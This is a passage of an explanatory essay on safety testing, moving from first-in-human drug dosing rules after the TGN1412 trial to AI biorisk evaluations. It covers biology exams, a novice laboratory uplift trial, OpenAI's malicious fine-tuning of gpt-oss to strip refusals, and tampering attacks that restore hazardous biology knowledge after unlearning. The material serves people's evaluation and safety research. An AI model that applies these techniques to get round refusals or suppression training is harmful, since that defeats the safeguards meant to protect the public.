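European regulators issued a guideline on first trials in people in 2007 and revised it in 2017. *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017), an article from the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, attributes the revision to a French trial of a pain drug from the Portuguese company Bial, in which one healthy volunteer died and five were seriously injured. The new version also covers trials that combine several early studies under one plan, as van Gerven and Bonelli explain in *Commentary on the EMA Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2018).

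The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) asks companies to estimate the MABEL as well as the NOAEL. The starting dose for healthy volunteers should normally be below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. Companies can base the starting dose on the MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. The guideline also warns against the mistake made with the macaques, which was to assume that a close match between the human and animal versions of a drug's target guarantees similar effects.

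At each new dose, one volunteer should normally receive the drug first, though another may receive a placebo at the same time. Researchers then watch for reactions before dosing the rest of the group, and they stop if even one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction to the drug. This limits how many people are harmed even if nobody foresaw the hazard, but it doesn't make the first dose any safer.

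### Where default factors still work

The European Medicines Agency kept the older method and still calls the NOAEL "a generally accepted benchmark for safety when derived from appropriate animal studies". For chemicals in food, regulators commonly divide the NOAEL by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people.

Such factors work well for most chemicals because people and other mammals share most of the biology that poisons disrupt. A chemical that damages a rat's liver will often damage a human liver too. Rats and humans may absorb the chemical or break it down at different rates, or their organs may differ in sensitivity, but a safety factor can allow for these differences.

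This method suited TGN1412 poorly because the drug's designers had tailored it to a human receptor. The Register noted that such tailoring was partly intended to avoid adverse reactions, but it also makes animal tests less informative. For antibodies and similar drugs, the European Medicines Agency therefore discourages tests in species that lack a relevant response. If no suitable species exists, the agency suggests testing the drug in animals that carry the human target, or testing a version made for the animal's own target.

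Even these substitutes can miss the harm. Sims describes rats that received an antibody against their own CD28 and developed swollen spleens and lymph nodes, but not the volunteers' cytokine storm. In mice with a human immune system, TGN1412's parent antibody did reduce the number of T cells in the blood, as TGN1412 did in the volunteers. But nobody had measured how the effect changed with dose, so the mouse results could have revealed a danger without indicating a safe starting dose.

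## Biology exams for AI models and the laboratory trial that followed

Directly testing whether an AI model helps terrorists make biological weapons would be too dangerous, so AI developers have relied on substitutes, beginning with written exams. They worry that a novice could get guidance from a model that would otherwise have to come from an experienced scientist. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to carry out such attacks rarely have the expertise, and that widespread access to AI could close that gap.

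Laboratory work often fails at first, even for trained scientists. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes a molecular biologist who compares a new protocol (a written lab procedure) to a meringue recipe that a cook has to adapt to a different kitchen. Whoever guides a novice must be able to work out what went wrong. If a model can't do this when an expert describes the failure clearly, it is unlikely to do it when a novice leaves out important details.

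The ordering assumption for the exams is therefore that any model able to guide a novice through making a weapon would also score well. The exams are stricter than deployment because they remove most of the obstacles. Each question contains the relevant facts, and nobody has to carry out the answer by hand.

### What the exams ask

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

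The format makes a score of 22% look worse than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged just over 90% correctly would get 55%.

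ProtocolQA, from the start-up FutureHouse, tests whether a model can repair a faulty procedure. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the test uses published protocols with steps changed or left out. The model is given the result that the faulty protocol would produce and has to work out which step to correct.

How models compared with experts depended on the form of the questions. In the multiple-choice version, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% in September 2024, close to the human experts' 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. OpenAI then rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored below the scientists' median of 42%, but every model beat the human average of 40%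 on a set of 350 virology questions.

If guiding a novice requires the skill that ProtocolQA tests, a clear failure on that exam should be enough by itself to rule out the danger. But a model that scores below the median scientist may still have the skill. A novice might make progress with a mediocre adviser, and nobody has established how good the adviser has to be.

The exams are also less strict than deployment in one way, because the model usually answers each question once, while a real user could question several models for hours. This difference can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices using AI models scored 27.8% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very difficult problems, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But on most of the other exams, the best model alone scored higher than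 the novices using models.

By late 2026, even models whose weights anyone can download scored well above the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models on questions that don't require images.

| Exam | Subject | Questions | Expert level | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Faults in virology experiments | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
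| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The expert level on the virology test is the experts' actual score. On the other tests, it is a threshold that SecureBio says is above the experts' median or mean. All 13 models exceeded the expert level on the pathogen and molecular biology tests. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on the first three exams, so a model that often refuses could know more than its score suggests. Developers can avoid false reassurance from such low scores by testing a helpful-only model.

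### How the clear result was lost

As long as models did badly on such exams, developers could argue that the models were safe to release because they were too incompetent to help. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that developers implicitly relied on low scores in this way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year.

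Planned Obsolescence had warned that developers would then be in a difficult position, because a model that fails the exams is probably safe but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The blog predicted that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had tested the model on virology questions, long virology tasks and designing DNA sequences that evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It had also run trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, people did notably better with the model. *System card*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to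 require stronger protection under its rules. Anthropic therefore released the model with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks on a computer. Google also strengthened its precautions that year. Hindustan Times reports that the three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

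None of the companies had shown that its model would enable an attack, but without a clear result the exams could no longer support a claim of safety. The high scores could have been false alarms, as tumours in rodents given the highest tolerated dose can be. Adding safeguards let the companies release the models before they knew whether the scores reflected a real danger.

### The newer thresholds

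Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it AI Safety Level 3 protections. The company judges that the model does not reach CB-2. It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Sonnet 5.5, also released in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

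For the smaller models, Anthropic relied partly on comparison with more capable ones. Haiku 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so if Opus 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2, Haiku 5.5 shouldn't either. This resembles testing a steriliser on the toughest spores, but models do not rank in the same order on every task. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Anthropic evaluated Haiku 5.5 only with automated tests, without human experts or participants.

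Whether a model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, is also becoming harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a reprint of the system card's summary. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" such groups make new weapons and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but not the new one. A finding that a model falls below the new threshold therefore supports a weaker safety claim than the same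 finding would have under the old one.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but points out that this judgement depends heavily on human evaluations that fewer than ten experts may have done. It estimates that human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, poor elicitation may have kept the model's score down. The review also criticises Anthropic for not having an outside organisation check its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons.

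Reflection AI justifies its release differently. It rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited" on the grounds that the model adds no material danger beyond that of comparable open models. Because the rating concerns only the effect of one more release, it can be true even if all of these models are dangerous, and Beam's high exam scores don't contradict it.

### The trial in a real laboratory

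The exams can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest randomised trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science.

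An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

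1. Measure small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette.
2. Grow human cells without contaminating them.
3. Assemble pieces of DNA into two specified rings, known as plasmids.
4. Produce a harmless virus in human cells.
5. Measure the amount of a particular RNA in a sample.

Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no protocols. The participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

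The main measure was how many people completed tasks two to four, the core of the process. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. They also divided tasks two to five into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

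Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

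### Whether the trial could have detected an effect

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

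The trial had a sensitivity of 36% to an effect of that size. With a false alarm rate of 5%, finding no effect multiplies the odds that such an effect exists by 0.64 ÷ 0.95, which reduces them by only about a third. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a larger effect, a tripling of the odds.

The actual counts provide a little more information, because the AI group did slightly worse. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A threefold increase is therefore unlikely, but the roughly twofold increase that the researchers had expected remains possible.

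A positive control, like moxifloxacin in the heart-rhythm studies, would have made the result easier to interpret. Hong and colleagues could have given a third group an experienced human mentor. If that group had also completed the core tasks only 6% of the time, eight weeks would have been too short to show the benefit of even good help. The researchers set the final target for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve, so at least that task was feasible for trained people.

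The trial also had no group of trained biologists using the models, so it didn't measure how much the models help people who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise may explain why other studies have found AI models useful to working scientists.

In some ways, the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The laboratory was fully equipped, the DNA task was simpler than the usual work, and nobody had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues also arranged for the models to run without their safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. But a determined attacker could work more than four hours a day, study at home, and use better models than those of mid-2025.

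Planned Obsolescence had proposed a more demanding trial, in which novices would make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, about three months and access to a secure laboratory, and would have to find the protocol and buy the equipment. If novices succeeded with AI under these conditions, the result would be harder to dismiss as a false alarm. But their failure would be less reassuring than failure in an easier trial, because they might have failed at a step that a better-prepared attacker could manage.

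### Whether the exams raise false alarms

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA. If those scores meant that a model could replace an expert mentor, the AI group should have done much better than it did. The trial is therefore good evidence that an exam score does not directly measure how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

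Part of the gap arose because the novices didn't always know what to ask, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

The models also gave bad advice. In the DNA task, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The participants were therefore held back by the models' errors as well as by their own lack of practical skill. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because developers can correct bad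 advice even if novices remain clumsy.

AI models helped novices much more with work they could do on a screen. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little biology experience tasks from eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

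These results come from small groups, with ten people doing the written exams and 47 others doing the longer tasks that required programming. On one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that much of the models' usual help came from finding such a paper. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the study with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help far more with digital work than with physical work.

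That supports Olvera's view in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the exams cover only the part of the job where AI helps most. Making a weapon takes many steps, and each has to succeed. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time. Help with planning alone would barely change those odds.

However, by the same arithmetic, a modest benefit is important if it applies to every step. Multiplying each 50% chance by the trial's estimate of 1.42 gives 71%. All seven steps would then succeed about 9% of the time, nearly 12 times as often as without the benefit. The trial showed no such cumulative benefit across its three core tasks, but it had only nine completions in total, so it could easily have missed one.

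The evidence partly supports both readings. The 2025 exam results were probably a false alarm if they were taken to mean that a model could guide an untrained person through all the laboratory work. They correctly indicated that models could help novices with difficult biological problems. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of that time provided a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, and it gives no reassurance about the models of 2026. The exams can't settle the question for those models either, because scoring above the experts no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones when all 13 models in a comparison do so.

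### Later trials

In the later trials that developers have reported, participants were graded on written plans instead of laboratory work. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial. Participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The average score ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. If the improvement in written plans carries over even partly to laboratory work, the 2025 trial understates what newer models can do.

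Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from another company. A specialist graded the plans on 14 criteria, but nobody tested whether they would work. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, one of whom scored 56.

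Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do by other means, and the trial could only compare the two models with each other. The single score of 56 also matters, despite the median of zero, because an attack needs only one capable novice. With ten people per model, the trial could easily have missed a type of person whom Beam would help as much. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

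## Training a model to do harm before releasing it

A score on a biology exam applies to the model as its developer left it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The developer can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers or withdraw access to them.

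Developers of earlier open models often reported only how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after someone trained the refusals away. OpenAI's researchers ran a harsher test before the company released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do. They call this training malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

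People can retrain an open model after its release, so a test that includes retraining is realistic. The test is stricter than deployment only if OpenAI's researchers are better at this training than real attackers.

### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is generous, because the original training run would also have cost a seven-figure sum. According to OpenAI, that run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

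The researchers removed almost all of the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The model kept its ability to answer difficult science questions. They also trained it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

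The researchers used the same training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, a system few attackers could match. They also note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

### What the training achieved

In biology, the largest gains came where refusals had hidden the model's ability. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored higher than the experts. The table combines the results of Wallace and colleagues with the expert scores that OpenAI published with the model.

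| Biology test | Expert level | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median) and 54% | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

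OpenAI kept the weights of o3, an earlier model, private. TroubleshootingBench is a set of questions about errors in unpublished protocols, which the model could not have seen in training. The ProtocolQA result is the most reassuring of the four, because the researchers had trained the model on very similar problems and it still scored lower than the scientists.

The training barely helped in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the model improved by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI puts its final score three percentage points below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

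Removing refusals could not help, because the released model had never refused these cybersecurity tasks. Browsing didn't help either. The trained model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

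An attacker can also try again. The researchers estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Making that many attempts on a live system could expose an attacker, but someone looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source software could make them without that risk.

### "Below o3, which is below High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create known threats. The argument that gpt-oss is below the threshold has three premises.

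1. OpenAI's training brought out at least as much ability as a real attacker's training would.
2. The trained model is less capable than o3.
3. o3 is below the High threshold.

If all three are true, an attacker can't train gpt-oss to reach High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High even after the malicious training.

The trained model did worse than o3 on most of the tests. But it did slightly better on unwritten laboratory knowledge, and the two averaged about the same on four other biology tests by SecureBio. Both scored zero on the simulated networks, so those results can't be used to rank them. A model weaker than o3 overall could also be better at the one skill a particular attacker lacks.

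The rating of o3 is harder to check. METR, which reviewed the study for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. It had beaten the experts on all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Being below o3 therefore leaves little room for error, and o3's own rating depended heavily on one exam. An earlier version of that exam had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The premise is easier to accept in cybersecurity, because OpenAI judged even its most capable released models to be well below High.

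OpenAI has not published the test scores that would count as High. Its descriptions of the experts' scores are also inconsistent. Wallace and colleagues call 54% on ProtocolQA the experts' 80th percentile, while the model card calls it their consensus. OpenAI describes its decision as "a holistic process" that also considers safeguards and how an attack might happen. When METR raised the matter again, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

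An outsider therefore can't tell how far below the threshold o3 was, or whether OpenAI kept the threshold fixed after seeing the results. The CiPA researchers avoided doubt about whether they had moved their thresholds by fixing their heart-drug model's risk boundaries before testing it on new drugs. METR suggests developers could share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation, and update them when the tests change.

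The remaining premise, that OpenAI's training was at least as effective as any attacker's, is the weakest. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. Their training data were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A claim about the worst case needs an upper bound on the model's ability, but OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity scores "likely represent lower bounds".

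There is some evidence that the missing documents matter little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their usual size for gpt-oss, but not for another of its models, o4-mini. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This suggests that an attacker couldn't gain much quickly by adding biology data, although a comparison of only two models is weak evidence.

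### A release that nobody can undo

The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests when better tools appear and add safeguards if the results get worse. OpenAI can't add safeguards to copies of gpt-oss that people already have, so its judgement about the model has to remain true for as long as people keep those copies.

The cybersecurity results are somewhat concerning because better software around a model can make up for its poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which such software helped a model keep track of its work and delegate tasks to other copies of itself. The Naptime project had already shown how much GPT-4 Turbo could gain from better tools without retraining.

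An attacker may also benefit from someone else's retraining. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Attackers could use the improved model without the start-up's money or skills. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker didn't cover this possibility, so METR did not assess it.

This matters less for gpt-oss than it did in 2025, because an attacker could start with a newer open model instead. By late 2026, the open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored well above experts on several biology exams.

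### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI could not undo the release, so it also gave more weight than usual to how much danger gpt-oss would add to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It matched Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the long questions about biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three. It was clearly better than the others only on TroubleshootingBench.

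The rival models did not get the malicious training or the same tools. This makes the comparison stricter, since training them too would probably have raised their scores and reduced any lead that gpt-oss had. A rival matching gpt-oss without that training is good evidence that gpt-oss added little in the area tested. On TroubleshootingBench, the comparison can't show how much of gpt-oss's lead would have remained if the rivals had received the same training and tools.

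However, this leaves the rivals' worst case unknown. As with Reflection AI's rating of Beam, gpt-oss could add little danger even if the rivals were already dangerous. Test scores also leave out practical reasons to prefer a model, such as how easily people can retrain and run it, which Wallace and colleagues mention. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases. Suppose developers regard a release as harmless if it scores no more than three points above the best open model. Ten successive releases could each meet that standard and together raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

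*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that its results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract of a later conference version concludes instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. That claim fits the comparison with other open models, and it would be true even if the argument about o3 failed.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and another outside expert, Daniel Kang, to review the method before the release. It gave them an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, although the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

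METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. Among other things, OpenAI added biology training data closer to ProtocolQA, reported how removing refusals affected the results, and described the resources it assumed an attacker would have. METR considers the sixth recommendation, to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed.

OpenAI was more willing to improve the training than to add tests. By METR's count, it implemented five of seven recommendations about elicitation but only two of six about further evaluations. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers. It rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment for covering real laboratory problems imperfectly, replying that dropping the exam would leave a major gap.

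METR's review was narrow and did not judge whether the release was wise or whether OpenAI had put the threshold in the right place. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove, from its discussion of the threshold criteria, a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

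The review is good evidence that OpenAI fixed several weaknesses in its method. It is weaker evidence that gpt-oss is below the High threshold, because METR never saw it.

### Using altered models to estimate what prompts can do

Most users of a closed model can only send it prompts. Testers can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just 20 tokens. The worst answer they find is therefore only a lower bound on how bad the model's answers can get.

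Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, investigated whether testers can get a more cautious estimate by altering the model. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the research, explains that testers can change either the weights, usually by fine-tuning, or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

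The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They used eight suppression methods and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one version published by other researchers gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The prompts included strings of text found by automatic search and one written by a person. The suppression training had not used any of these prompts, so they could stand in for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

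The table shows the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. For each method, the table includes only the version that best combined suppression with general ability. Fluency is a score out of ten for answers to ordinary questions.

| Suppression method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
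| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
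| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Testers who only prompted the Erasure of Language Memory model would have seen it score 38% and might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 71%, slightly higher than the original model's score before any attack.

Two of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the model on biology texts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of these two did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The researchers also used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that only the team members from the institute had seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues conclude that the success of tampering can offer "conservative estimates" of the success of prompt attacks that the testers don't have.

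The researchers also looked at whether tampering could predict which models were most vulnerable to prompts. Milder attacks were the most useful for this, such as removing 15% of the weights, changing the activations or fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. Their success tended to rise and fall with that of the best prompt attack. With three attacks as predictors, the researchers could explain 82% of the variation in the worst prompt results when they included tampering, up from 77% without it.

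An attack that predicts which models are more vulnerable doesn't necessarily give an upper bound on the harm other attacks could bring out. For example, removing some of the weights might show which of two models is easier to attack, yet bring out less harm than a good prompt does. Fine-tuning on biology may bring out more harm than any prompt, but make all the models look equally vulnerable.

### Why the bound can fail

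Someone who can alter a model can also send it prompts, so the best attacker with the weights must do at least as well as the best attacker without them. But testers can only measure the attacks they run, which may not be the best possible. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%. An attacker with the weights could have used the prompt attack too, so testers who want a cautious estimate should run both kinds and use the higher result.

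The original model had no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. Che and colleagues found a similar exception when they repeated the experiment with refusals, attacking nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make them comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the prompt attacks on every version except an uncensored one, which already complied. Their short fine-tuning attacks seem better at restoring what earlier training suppressed than at adding new abilities. The gpt-oss results fit this explanation, since malicious training helped much more on biology questions the model had refused than on hacking tasks it had always attempted.

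The prompts were also fairly simple, because each attack had to work in a single message. In the refusal experiment, the researchers tried Cascade, a commercial attack that develops over several messages. Fine-tuning did not generally outperform it, although the two tended to succeed on the same models. Real attackers can hold long conversations, so the single-message results may make the bound look more reliable than it is.

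The 64 out of 65 figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The models are all versions of one small model, and most come in groups of eight made by the same method. Even if they were independent, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 7% for the five ordinary prompt attacks and 15% for the institute's attack. If each group counted as a single case, a perfect record on eight methods would still allow an exception rate of up to 31%.

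The results don't transfer well between subjects either. The researchers also tested the models on a different set of biology questions from the UK AI Security Institute. After controlling for each model's general knowledge of hazardous biology, they found that most tampering results from the original questions only weakly predicted the new scores.

### The comparison with structural engineering

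Che and colleagues base their approach on a principle from safety engineering, which is to test critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use. Engineers design buildings, for example, to withstand several times their expected load. A floor that is expected to carry 10 tonnes and holds 30 in a test has a safety margin of three.

A load test on a floor works because it applies more of the same stress the floor will bear in use. A floor that holds 30 tonnes will hold 10 tonnes placed in the same way. The test would not show whether the floor can withstand an earthquake or will still be safe after 20 years of rust.

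No one can say that a fine-tuning attack puts, for example, three times as much stress on a model as a prompt does, so the result has no numerical margin. The researchers found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. But the strongest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks, so that fine-tuning may be more like a different kind of load than a heavier one.

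The analogy fits better within a single kind of attack. Testers can fine-tune a model for longer, or with more examples, than they expect an attacker to, and report how much training it took to restore the knowledge. They still wouldn't know from this how the model responds to prompts.

### When nearly every model raises an alarm

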